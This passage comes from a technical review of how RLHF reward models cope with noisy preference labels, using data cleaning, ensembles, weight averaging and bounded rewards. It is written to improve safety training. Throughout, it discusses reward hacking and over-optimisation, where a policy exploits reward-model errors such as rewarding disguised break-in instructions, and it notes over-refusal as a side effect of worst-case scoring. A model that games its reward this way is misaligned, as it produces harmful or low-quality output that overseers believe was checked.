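A label can mislead because the labeller made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong response when tired. Labellers can also disagree after careful thought. If a response refuses but mentions that security questions are often easy to guess, one person may see a harmless remark and another a hint. A labeller can also correctly answer a question the developer did not mean to ask, as with "safer" in PKU-SafeRLHF. Unclear instructions have the same effect, as OpenAI later found with its own safety data.

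These problems need different remedies. Checking a label a second time corrects a careless mistake. Adding more labellers shows how much they disagree but doesn't resolve the disagreement. If the labellers were asked the wrong question, relabelling won't help until someone changes the question.

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, give formulas for slips and for uncertain judgements. They model slips by reversing each label with the same probability ε, however obvious the pair. For uncertain judgements, the chance of choosing the better response depends on the true difference in reward, Δ:

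$$P(\text{better response chosen}) = \sigma(\Delta/\omega).$$

A larger ω means that labellers are less certain. The two models behave differently as pairs become more clear-cut. In this illustration, slips reverse 20% of otherwise ordinary Bradley–Terry choices, and ω is 2:

| True difference in reward | Better response chosen, with 20% slips | Better response chosen, with uncertain judgement |
|---|---|---|
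| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 62% |
| 3 | 77% | 82% |
| 5 | 80% | 92% |

Slips can be told apart from uncertainty only in pairs where one response is obviously better. Meta's safety reward model agreed with Meta's annotators on 94% of the pairs in which they graded one response "significantly better". If 20% of labels had been random slips, that figure could not have been much above 80%, so slips explain little of the disagreement in Meta's data. The annotators for PKU-SafeRLHF had passed a screening test and still agreed on only 66.5% of safety rankings, which also suggests close calls or differing views more than carelessness.

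### Where the figure of 20–40% comes from

Papers on reward modelling often say that 20–40% of public preference data is noise. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) repeats the figure and cites three earlier papers, including a study of language models as judges. Just before that, it mentions that annotators at Anthropic and NVIDIA agreed only 60–70% of the time. They therefore disagreed 30–40% of the time, so the upper half of the noise range may simply be a disagreement rate. The Anthropic agreement rate probably comes from the small check in which its researchers agreed with workers 63% of the time.

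A rate of disagreement is not an error rate. If two people judge the same pair and each slips independently with probability ε, they agree with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2.$$

Agreement of 60–70% then corresponds to an error rate of 18–28%, and agreement of 63% to about 24%. This also assumes that every pair has a right answer and every disagreement comes from a mistake. If some disagreements reflect real differences in judgment, the error rate is lower.

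Other estimates rely on reward models. Im and Li cite two papers for an estimate above 25% in HH-RLHF. In one of them, *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), Wang and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset and looked for pairs where the rejected response still scored higher than the chosen one. Some of these pairs are mislabeled, but others have correct labels that were hard for the reward models to learn.

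*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives estimates for five datasets, made with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 6.1% |
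| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The three datasets with low estimates contain ratings of individual responses. HH-RLHF and SHP, which comes from votes on Reddit, record only which of two responses did better. Pan and colleagues work with single responses, so a good response that lost to a better one could look like a labelling error. This may explain much of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

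PKU-SafeRLHF's figures of 1.4% suspicious labels and 82.2% unsafe chosen responses are consistent. Pan and colleagues used the dataset's harm severity ratings for each response, which can be accurate even if nearly every response is harmful.

### What random flips do to a reward model

Suppose careful labellers would choose the refusal over the break-in instructions with probability p, and each label then flips with probability ε. The refusal ends up as the chosen response with probability

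$$\tilde{p} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p).$$

Even if p is 1, this is only 1 − ε. The largest margin that the data can justify is therefore

$$m_{\max} = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is 2.2 for a flip rate of 10%, 1.4 for 20% and 0.4 for 40%. A reward model with larger margins than this is treating the labels as more reliable than they are. The last of these limits is the one Anthropic imposed when it clamped its AI labels to 40–60%, in effect treating two labels in five as potentially wrong.

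Random flips shrink preferences without reversing them, as long as ε is below one half:

$$\tilde{p} - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big).$$

A weaker signal takes more data to detect. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly with 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate, so a flip rate of 20% requires about 2.8 times as many comparisons as no flips, and 40% requires 25 times as many. Im and Li prove a related result for DPO, IPO and SLiC in a simplified setting where prompts fall into two clusters with opposite preferences. If the clusters are well separated, the trained model makes almost no errors on new pairs as long as the flip rate is below one half by at least a margin that shrinks in proportion to √(log N / N), where N is the number of comparisons.

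Real reward models have limited data and can memorise individual mistakes. Zhang and colleagues flipped training labels at random and found that average accuracy over several test sets fell from 72.4% with the original labels to 67.8% with 20% flipped and 63.4% with 40% flipped. They also found that noisy reward models made simulated reinforcement learning less stable. The gold score rose when the policy was trained against a reward model fitted to clean data, but fell when the reward model was noisy.

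### Two ways to correct the loss

If developers know the flip rate, they can build it into the loss. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the usual loss on a pair with margin m. Label smoothing replaces it with

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m),$$

and the noise-corrected loss is

$$L_{\text{corr}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

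Applied to DPO, these are known as cDPO and rDPO.

Label smoothing gives each pair a target margin of log((1 − ε)/ε), so training does not push the reward model toward extreme confidence. But it does not correct flipped labels. If 20% of the labels on a clear case are wrong, the data already contain an 80:20 split, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 mixes the two sides again. The target falls from 80% to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, and the margin falls from 1.4 to 0.75.

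The noise-corrected loss does undo random flips on average. A correct label appears with probability 1 − ε and a flipped one with probability ε, so the expected loss is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(m)-\varepsilon\ell(-m)\big]+\varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)\ell(-m)-\varepsilon\ell(m)\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \ell(m).$$

The terms in ℓ(−m) cancel on average, which leaves the loss on clean labels. They don't cancel for a single pair, where the loss falls without limit as the margin grows, so a network that memorises a flipped pair can push its scores further and further in the wrong direction. Dividing by 1 − 2ε also amplifies random variation, fivefold at a flip rate of 40%.

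In Zhang and colleagues' tests, when 20% of the labels were flipped, average accuracy was 69.9% with smoothing and 70.0% with the corrected loss, compared with 67.8% with the standard loss. When 40% were flipped, both did slightly worse than the standard loss, even though the labels were flipped at random, as both losses assume.

Real flip rates also vary from pair to pair. Suppose half the pairs are easy and have no flips, while the other half are hard and have a flip rate of 40%. The average is 20%, but that rate is wrong for every pair. Inverting the formula for flips with ε = 0.2 turns a 60:40 split on a hard pair into a 67% preference, when the true figure is 100%. For an easy pair on which everyone agrees, it gives an impossible 133%. If most labellers are misled by break-in instructions that open with a paragraph about privacy law, the flip rate for such pairs is above one half, and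 both losses will teach the reward model to prefer the instructions.

### Estimating the noise in each pair

One way to allow for this variation is to estimate how strong each preference is. Wang and colleagues' method averages the margin over several reward models trained on the same data. A clearly negative average suggests a wrong label, and an average near zero suggests an ambiguous pair. Developers can flip the labels that look wrong and give the ambiguous pairs soft labels. An average margin of 0.2, for instance, corresponds to a 55% preference. For clear preferences, developers can require a wider margin, as Meta did using its annotators' grades. But the reward models learn from the same faulty labels they are used to check. If similar pairs all carry the same mistake, their average margins will make the wrong labels look like strong preferences.

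Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, instead predict a separate flip rate for every pair, written ε_x. Their predictor uses the lengths of the two responses, how surprising the text is to the model, and the model's own implicit scores. After a warm-up period, training alternates between this predictor and the language model, which minimises

$$L = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)\big],$$

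where p is the model's probability that the labelled winner is better. The table compares how strongly four losses push the model toward the label when the flip rate is 20%, calculated from Xu and colleagues' formulas.

| Model's probability for the labelled winner | Standard | Smoothed | Noise-corrected | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 1.28 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
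| 95% | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

The loss in the last column gives almost no weight to labels that contradict a confident model. This works well when the label is a mistake. When the model is confidently wrong, as it might be about the instructions with the paragraph on privacy law, the loss gives almost no weight to the labels that would correct it. If the predicted flip rate exceeds 50%, training pushes the model toward the opposite of the given label.

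Ambiguity and error can't be told apart from the labels alone. A 60:40 split could mean that careful people are divided, or that they all agree and 40% of the labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that their loss recovers the true preferences if the flip rates are correct, and that the predictor learns the correct flip rates if the preferences are correct. In practice, neither is known at the start, so the method depends heavily on whether features such as length predict mistakes.

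Pan and colleagues look for labels that don't fit with those of similar responses. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches each labelled response i with the model's prediction for some response j, at a cost of

$$C_{ij} = \lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 + \ell(r_i, \hat r_j).$$

The first part measures how different the two texts are, using fixed numerical representations z. The second measures how far the label r_i is from the predicted score. The algorithm finds the matching with the smallest total difference, but it may leave a set fraction of responses, ideally equal to the noise rate, unmatched. Responses whose labels disagree with those of similar texts add more to this total, so they tend to be left unmatched and drop out of training.

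When some labels in PKU-SafeRLHF were artificially flipped, SelectiveRM raised the share of variation in severity labels that the reward model explained from 64% to 77%. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained with SelectiveRM scored 0.745 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, compared with 0.727 for one trained with an ordinary reward model. The researchers acknowledge that the method could fail if noisy labels follow a consistent pattern. It could also discard a correct warning about a dangerous response that closely resembles many safe ones.

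### A benchmark of 13 cleaning methods

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Some methods used GPT-4o or reward models to find suspicious labels, then removed the pairs or flipped the labels. Others ignored the labels and selected pairs by properties such as the complexity of the prompt. The researchers applied each method to HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on the chosen responses, trained it further with DPO, and compared it with a model trained on the uncleaned data. A separate reward model scored the responses, and GPT-4o judged how often the model trained on cleaned data won or tied on 200 prompts.

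The results for the two safety datasets include these:

| Cleaning method | HH-RLHF: reward | HH-RLHF: win or tie | PKU-SafeRLHF: reward | PKU-SafeRLHF: win or tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | – | 6.32 | – |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 49.0% | 6.93 | 73.0% |
| Wang and colleagues' average margin, remove | 6.33 | 68.0% | 6.48 | 66.5% |
| Majority of six reward models, remove | 7.29 | 70.5% | 8.48 | 77.0% |
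| Majority of six reward models, flip | 7.01 | 69.5% | 3.18 | 55.0% |
| Keep the most complex prompts | 6.72 | 76.0% | 7.03 | 78.0% |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. No method had the best win-or-tie rate on all four, but keeping the most complex prompts did best on both safety datasets. Counting ties inflates these rates, since two identical models would tie every time and score 100%. Neither measure counts harmful responses separately, and a method that selects data with reward models may have an advantage when another reward model does the scoring.

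The case for majority-vote removal is stronger because it also helped with other base models and training algorithms. On both safety datasets, it raised the average reward for all five base models that Yeh and Li tried. It also raised the average reward for all eight training algorithms on HH-RLHF and for seven of the eight on PKU-SafeRLHF. Without cleaning, one of these algorithms, rDPO, the noise-corrected version of DPO, scored below ordinary DPO on all four datasets, so the correction did not help on real labels, at least with the settings used.

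Flipping labels halved the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li point out that a flip can fix a mistaken choice but not a pair in which both responses are harmful, and Kumar and colleagues' audit suggests that both responses are harmful in most of this dataset's pairs. In a sample of 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, many prompts were vague and gave little information to respond to, and some of the flagged labels were correct.

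Yeh and Li's explanation for why a committee beats a single judge is less convincing. They say that when both responses are harmful, a single judge keeps the pair about half the time, while the committee's mixed votes make removal more likely. But removal takes four votes out of six. If each vote were a coin toss, the committee would remove the pair only 34% of the time, less often than a single judge would. The committee may instead be more accurate on other pairs.

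### Two reward models that check each other

Zhang and colleagues filter the data during training, using two reward models trained side by side. For each batch, each model selects the pairs whose labels its scores most strongly support, and the other model trains on that selection. If the estimated noise rate is 20%, each model passes on 80% of the batch. Training also moves from pairs with large margins to pairs with small ones, so that both models develop at a similar pace.

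| Labels flipped | Standard reward model | Two models filtering for each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| 20% | 67.8% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 63.4% | 68.2% |

The figures are average accuracies over the test sets. A version in which one model filtered its own data did worse, which fits the idea that a model tends to confirm its own mistakes. The method also improved policies trained by reinforcement learning. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 rated the policy's response better than a reference answer 55% of the time and worse 16% of the time. For a policy trained against a standard reward model, the figures were 40% and 21%.

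Randomly flipped labels are the easiest noise for such a filter to detect, because correct labels on similar pairs outnumber the wrong ones. But the filter's two models can also share a systematic error, as Anthropic's pair of reward models can, and each will then pass wrong labels to the other as reliable.

### When a valid label looks like noise

All these filters treat disagreement with a model as evidence that the label is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the half of HH-RLHF that was easiest to fit produced a better policy than one trained on the whole dataset. But they describe the pairs with high loss as "potentially difficult or noisy", because a high loss does not distinguish between the two.

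Kumar and colleagues kept the hard pairs, training in three stages from easy to hard and updating the reference model between stages. They called a pair hard if the untrained model's own answer resembled the unsafe response more than the safe one. Averaged over three models and three benchmarks, 9.9% of responses were harmful with their method, compared with 23.5% with standard DPO. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the hard pairs, but it does show that a model can train on them and become safer. The labels may explain why this result differs from Zhang and colleagues', since a judge had already checked Kumar and colleagues' pairs. If so, hard pairs could be the ones most worth relabelling, rather than the first to delete. For Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of reward models from 2025, humans and AI together curated tens of millions of pairs.

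Heavy filtering can also leave rare harms with few examples. Malware and cyberattacks account for 2.1% of the prompts in PiKacHHU, or about 230 pairs, and child sexual abuse for 0.9%, or about 100. With standard DPO, models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of test prompts in categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data, compared with 16.5% in the other categories. Some of the rare categories may be harder regardless of how many examples they have, but a developer who removes nearly nine pairs in ten should check what remains in each category.

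Minority judgements are at risk for a similar reason. Suppose 100 people each label a pair like the one with the hint about security questions. Eighty see no harm in the hint and prefer the response that contains it, while 20 recognise the danger and choose the other. A reward model trained on all 100 labels learns a margin of 1.4 in favour of the hint, which reflects the split. If a filter removes the 20 as noise, the remaining labels look unanimous and the margin can grow without limit. Yeh and Li acknowledge that their benchmark cannot measure how many valid labels each method discards, because nobody knows which labels are correct. Developers could train on the actual split if each pair had several labels, but HH-RLHF records only one worker's choice per comparison.

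## Tests of ensembles, weight averaging and reward shaping

Even with cleaner labels, a reward model still makes mistakes on responses unlike any in its training data. Developers can detect some of these mistakes with an ensemble, which is a group of reward models used together. Models trained on the same labels often disagree about unfamiliar responses, and developers can treat the disagreement as a warning.

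*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested this by repeating Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy experiment with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. The researchers ran the experiment both with these labels unchanged and with 25% of them reversed, to imitate disagreement among people. They trained five proxies on the same labels, varying only the starting values of the final layer and the order of the training pairs.

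### Three ways to combine five scores

Coste and colleagues compared three formulas for turning the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of k reward models into one:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \big(R_i - R_{\text{mean}}\big)^2.$$

The last formula subtracts the variance of the scores, which measures how much the reward models disagree, multiplied by a weight λ. One response opens with a paragraph of concern about privacy law and then explains how to break into the email account. Suppose four of the five reward models give it a high score because of that paragraph and the fifth does not.

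| Response | Five scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance-penalised (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised instructions | 3, 3, 3, 2, −1 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.80 |
| Refusal | 1.2, 1.1, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |

The instructions score higher under the mean, while the refusal scores higher under the other two formulas. The variance penalty only just puts the refusal ahead, since the instructions would score higher with any λ below about 0.42. The right λ also depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

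Worst-case scoring has no λ to tune, but it always uses the lowest score in the ensemble. If one of the five models misclassifies a locked-out user's question as an attempted break-in, a good answer gets that model's low score, even if the other four rate it highly. In safety training, this could cause over-refusal.

### Results for best-of-n and PPO

With best-of-n, the researchers chose from up to 12,500 responses per prompt. All three formulas beat the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Worst-case and variance-penalised scoring showed no over-optimisation. The mean over-optimised when labels were noisy, because one model that greatly overrates a response can raise the average enough for that response to be chosen.

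Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, worst-case and variance-penalised scoring reduced it but did not eliminate it. Combining these methods with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing gold reward. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less.

How much the reward models disagreed during PPO helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% when it maximised the variance-penalised score. The policy trained on the mean had moved toward responses that some of the models overrated.

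Ensembles of four or five models did about equally well, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse. The benefit persisted when each proxy was nearly as large as the policy. But one gold model produced all the labels, so the experiment could not test for errors that real human preferences might cause in every proxy.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They also tested whether reward models make similar mistakes because they start from the same pretrained network. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size.

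The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, but they differed much more in which response they ranked first. When the largest models each picked the best of 16 replies from a helpful assistant, two with the same pretraining picked the same one 55% of the time, compared with 44% for two with different pretraining.

The researchers then built ensembles of five reward models. The table covers the largest models, with scores averaged within each ensemble, and gives the share of prompts on which the chosen response beat one from the starting policy. A still larger reward model judged which response was better.

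| Reward used to choose | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it judged, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the test with PaLM 2, a separate language model, as the judge. Ensembles with different pretraining seeds still did clearly better on summaries, but the difference between the two kinds of ensemble was not statistically significant for helpful replies.

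In reinforcement learning, ensembles of reward models with different pretraining seeds delayed over-optimisation. With the smallest reward models, reducing the KL penalty's weight from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the judge's average score for helpful replies from 1.03 to −0.35 when a single reward model was used. For ensembles that averaged their members' scores, it fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with different fine-tuning seeds and from 1.75 to 1.22 with different pretraining seeds.

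Some failures affected every ensemble. After training for helpfulness, about half the replies contained lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. In each case, all five reward models favoured the change, so their scores did not reveal the problem.

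A standard formula shows why adding more models does not solve this. If each model's error has variance σ² and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the error of their mean has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right).$$

Averaging five reward models with independent errors cuts the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. Worst-case scoring, which uses the lowest score in the ensemble, is also weak against shared errors. If all five models give the disguised instructions a 3, the mean and minimum are both 3 and the scores have zero variance.

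Coste and colleagues started all their proxy reward models of a given size from the same pretrained network, and many of the paired reward models in other experiments also shared a pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that Anthropic checked for over-optimisation using two reward models built on the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores may have understated the problem.

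### Cheaper ensembles and weight averaging

An ensemble of five needs five times the memory and computation of one reward model. To reduce this, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used three small scoring layers that share a single network. Under PPO, they achieved gold rewards similar to those of three separate models. But sharing most of the network probably makes their errors more alike. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which models with separate LoRA modules (small sets of trainable weights added to a shared network) resisted reward hacking better than models with only separate final layers.

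*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes training a single reward model to score cautiously. Training lowers the model's scores for responses that a policy would select by best-of-n, while still requiring the model to fit the preference data. If the model overrates a type of response that no labeller has compared, this training can lower the score, even though the members of an ensemble might have agreed on the high score.

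Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, combined the models themselves. They fine-tuned M reward models with different settings, then averaged each weight across them:

$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

Averaging the reward models' weights produces one network that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. This works because the models share their pretraining, which keeps their weights close enough that the averaged network is at least as accurate as the models are on average. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce nonsense. The need for shared pretraining rules out the different pretraining seeds that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful.

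Weight averaging reduced the effect of wrong labels. When the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels, the fine-tuned reward models reproduced nearly half of the reversed labels. The models were right on about 77% of new pairs from the same source, so they had evidently memorised many of the wrong labels. A network made by averaging the models' weights reproduced fewer wrong labels than an ensemble of the same models did.

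Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network. If a fine-tuning run learns some feature of the text with probability p, an ensemble of many runs gives the feature a weight proportional to p, while weight averaging gives it a weight proportional to p². The weight of a feature learned in 90% of runs drops from 0.9 to 0.81, but the weight of one learned in 20% of runs drops from 0.2 to 0.04. Memorised mistakes tend to vary between runs, so weight averaging shrinks them the most.

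Weight averaging could help or harm safety. Nearly every run might learn to reward paragraphs of concern, and averaging would preserve that error. Averaging would also mostly remove the ability to recognise a rare kind of harm if only a few runs had learned it.

In reinforcement learning, a policy trained with the averaged model won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model. The comparisons covered only summaries, and the same language model produced the training labels and judged the results. The score from a separate control model still fell eventually. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the fall but did not raise the peak score.

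### Fewer passes and rewards centred near zero

Memorisation is also the reason to limit how often a reward model sees its training data. InstructGPT's developers found that even one pass could cause overfitting if they shuffled all the comparisons together. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs, so a single pass can train the network on the same text eight times. They instead put all the pairs from one prompt into the same update. The safe number of passes depends on the design. In *Scalable Ensembling*, the version with shared layers needed one pass, while the separate models had three.

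Centring addresses the missing zero point in Bradley–Terry scores. Because each reward model can add a different constant to its scores for a prompt, one model's 3 may mean the same as another's 13. The minimum or the variance of such scores then measures little more than the constants. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y_c)+r(x,y_r)\big)^2.$$

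With η set to 0.01, the value used for the helpfulness and summary-quality data, scores of 11.5 and 10.5 incur a penalty of 4.84. Shifting the scores to 0.5 and −0.5 keeps the margin at 1 and reduces the penalty to zero. The penalty puts the models on a common scale, but a score of zero doesn't mean that a response is safe enough, because the scores for a pair of unsafe responses will also be centred on zero.

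### Bounded rewards

PPO has an additional problem with very large scores. Its value model has to predict the reward, and extreme rewards make the prediction harder and can lead to excessive updates. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big),$$

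where $y_{\text{ref}}$ is a response from the starting model. This is the Bradley–Terry probability that the new response is better than the reference. If a response improves from level with the reference to 1 point above it, its reward rises from 0.50 to 0.73. Improving from 5 points above to 6 adds only 0.004, so the policy gains almost nothing by pushing a high score higher.

The researchers trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO for one pass over UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained model's responses with the starting model's on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, using a win rate adjusted for response length.

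| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract running mean, divide by standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clip to within one standard deviation of running mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a centred sigmoid | 47.6% |
| WARM, five models | 60.7% |
| Rescale between lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% |
| Centred sigmoid | 70.8% |

Normalising rewards by their mean and standard deviation, much as Meta did for Llama 2-Chat, keeps their size steady. It doesn't change which response scores highest, so a policy can still exploit the same errors. Clipping probably failed because the limits moved with the running mean, so the maximum reward rose as the policy's scores rose. In a separate test, a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking.

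Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on the variance of the total reward, but with their PPO settings it allows a variance of up to a million. The reward's range gives a more informative limit, because the reward without the KL penalty stays between 0 and 1, and any such quantity has a variance of at most 0.25.

Further tests used the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Without shaping, PPO eventually collapsed on Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1-8B, while the sigmoid reward kept training stable. Qwen3-4B showed no clear collapse with or without it. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no value model to destabilise. Even with PPO, shaping barely improved the best policy found during training. Mainly, it kept the policy good for longer, so developers could stop when the reward levelled off without finding the exact peak.

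The sigmoid weakens the penalty for catastrophic responses because it also levels off at low scores. If one response in a thousand is catastrophic and the reward model scores it −200, the average raw reward falls by about 0.2, but the average sigmoid reward falls by no more than 0.001. The sigmoid reward also depends on the reference response. If the starting model's reference answer to the email question gives break-in instructions, slightly milder instructions earn more than 0.5.

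### Stopping a reward at its useful limit

When a reward has several components, one can go wrong before the others. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed finding the useful range of each component and keeping the policy from going beyond it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes and adapts this method. Developers first train a policy against the reward model without a KL penalty and compare its scores with a gold standard. The proxy score at which quality stops improving is called the "proxy point". In the real training run, the policy stays as close as possible to its starting point while each component reaches its proxy point.

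Each component has a weight between −1 and 1 that changes during training. While the component's score is below its proxy point, the weight rises and encourages the policy to increase the score. If the score goes above that point, the weight falls and can become negative, which pushes the score back down. If harmlessness peaks earlier than helpfulness, as in the example calculated from Gao and colleagues' formula, changing the weights this way would hold harmlessness near its best value while helpfulness continued to improve.

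The original version used the tanh function to keep each weight between −1 and 1, which made the weights slow to respond near those limits. Lowering tanh's input from 3 to 2, for example, reduces the weight only from 0.995 to 0.964, so a component could keep most of its weight long after reaching its target. The 2025 adaptation instead clips the weights at −1 and 1. Both versions need a gold standard to find the proxy points. For safety, that would mean judging many responses from a policy deliberately trained too far.

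Safe RLHF's changing penalty is a related constraint, but it limits harm instead of locating the point where a score stops being useful. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* notes that the usual guarantees for such penalties hold only for an average over training, and developers cannot usefully average the weights of successive large policies. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) seeks a guarantee for the final policy instead. Its objective gives fixed weights to goals developers are willing to trade off and changing weights to those that must meet a limit.

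### How normalising a sum can erase the safety signal

If developers add safety and helpfulness scores before GRPO normalises the total within a group, the score with the larger spread dominates. For example, four responses to the email question might have safety scores of 0 or 1 and helpfulness scores out of 10.

| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Sum | Sum normalised | Each normalised, then added |
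|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.39 | −0.34 |
| Refusal with useful advice | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.28 | 0.55 |
| Partial instructions | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.28 | −0.55 |
| Full instructions | 0 | 8 | 8 | 1.39 | 0.34 |

Normalising the sum makes the full break-in instructions the most strongly rewarded response. The sum can also completely hide a difference in safety between responses. If one response scores 1 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, and another scores 0 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, both total 1 and GRPO rewards them equally.

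Normalising each component separately gives safety and helpfulness the same spread, and the refusal with useful advice gets the highest reward. However, the full instructions still get a positive reward, so training would make them more likely. Doubling the weight on normalised safety changes the four rewards to 0.66, 1.55, −1.55 and −0.66, so training would discourage both sets of instructions.

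Separate normalisation can also magnify trivial differences. If three responses score 0.98 for safety and a fourth scores 0.99, the fourth gets a normalised score of 1.73, higher than any safety score in the table. On prompts where every response is safe, the policy would be trained on noise in the safety scores. Setting a minimum standard deviation would limit this effect.

Giving a reward component more weight does not always improve a model's score on it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to produce formal descriptions of business processes. Under a reward that gave 60% of its weight to correct syntax, a Llama model settled into a narrow range of mostly invalid outputs and scored 0.662 on syntax, compared with 0.926 under a different reward. A Qwen model responded better to the weights. The experiment did not involve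 safety, but it is a reason to measure harmful responses directly after changing the weight on a safety reward.

### Few tests on judgements of harm

The main experiments on ensembles, weight averaging and bounded rewards used general instructions, summaries or helpfulness data, and none trained its reward models on harmlessness comparisons. Most safety tests concern constraints instead, as does recent work. For example, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) balances reward against cost while the language model generates a response, without changing the model's weights.

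In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) studied a safety reward model whose training data left out some categories of harm. The model gave a score of 3.91 to a response that explained how to conceal the disposal of toxic chemicals, including how to remove identifying evidence, but only 3.48 to one that urged a violent user to seek alternatives. Environmental damage was one of the missing categories, so an ensemble trained on the same data could easily make the same mistake.

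Their method compares the reward model with the starting policy instead of with other reward models. For each response, it calculates

$$\text{conflict} = \left|\frac{r(x,y)-\mu_r}{\sigma_r} - \frac{\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)-\mu_\pi}{\sigma_\pi}\right|,$$

where the means and standard deviations come from several responses to the same prompt. If a response's reward is two standard deviations above average and its log-probability is one below, the conflict is 3. People then review the responses with the greatest conflict, and developers use their judgements to retrain the reward model before training the policy.

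Liu and colleagues report better alignment on two tasks, even when they began with a biased reward model. The measure can miss a harmful response that both networks rate highly, because their ratings then agree. It may also flag responses for being long, since total log-probability falls with every additional word.

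## OpenAI's rule-based rewards and the safe-completion method

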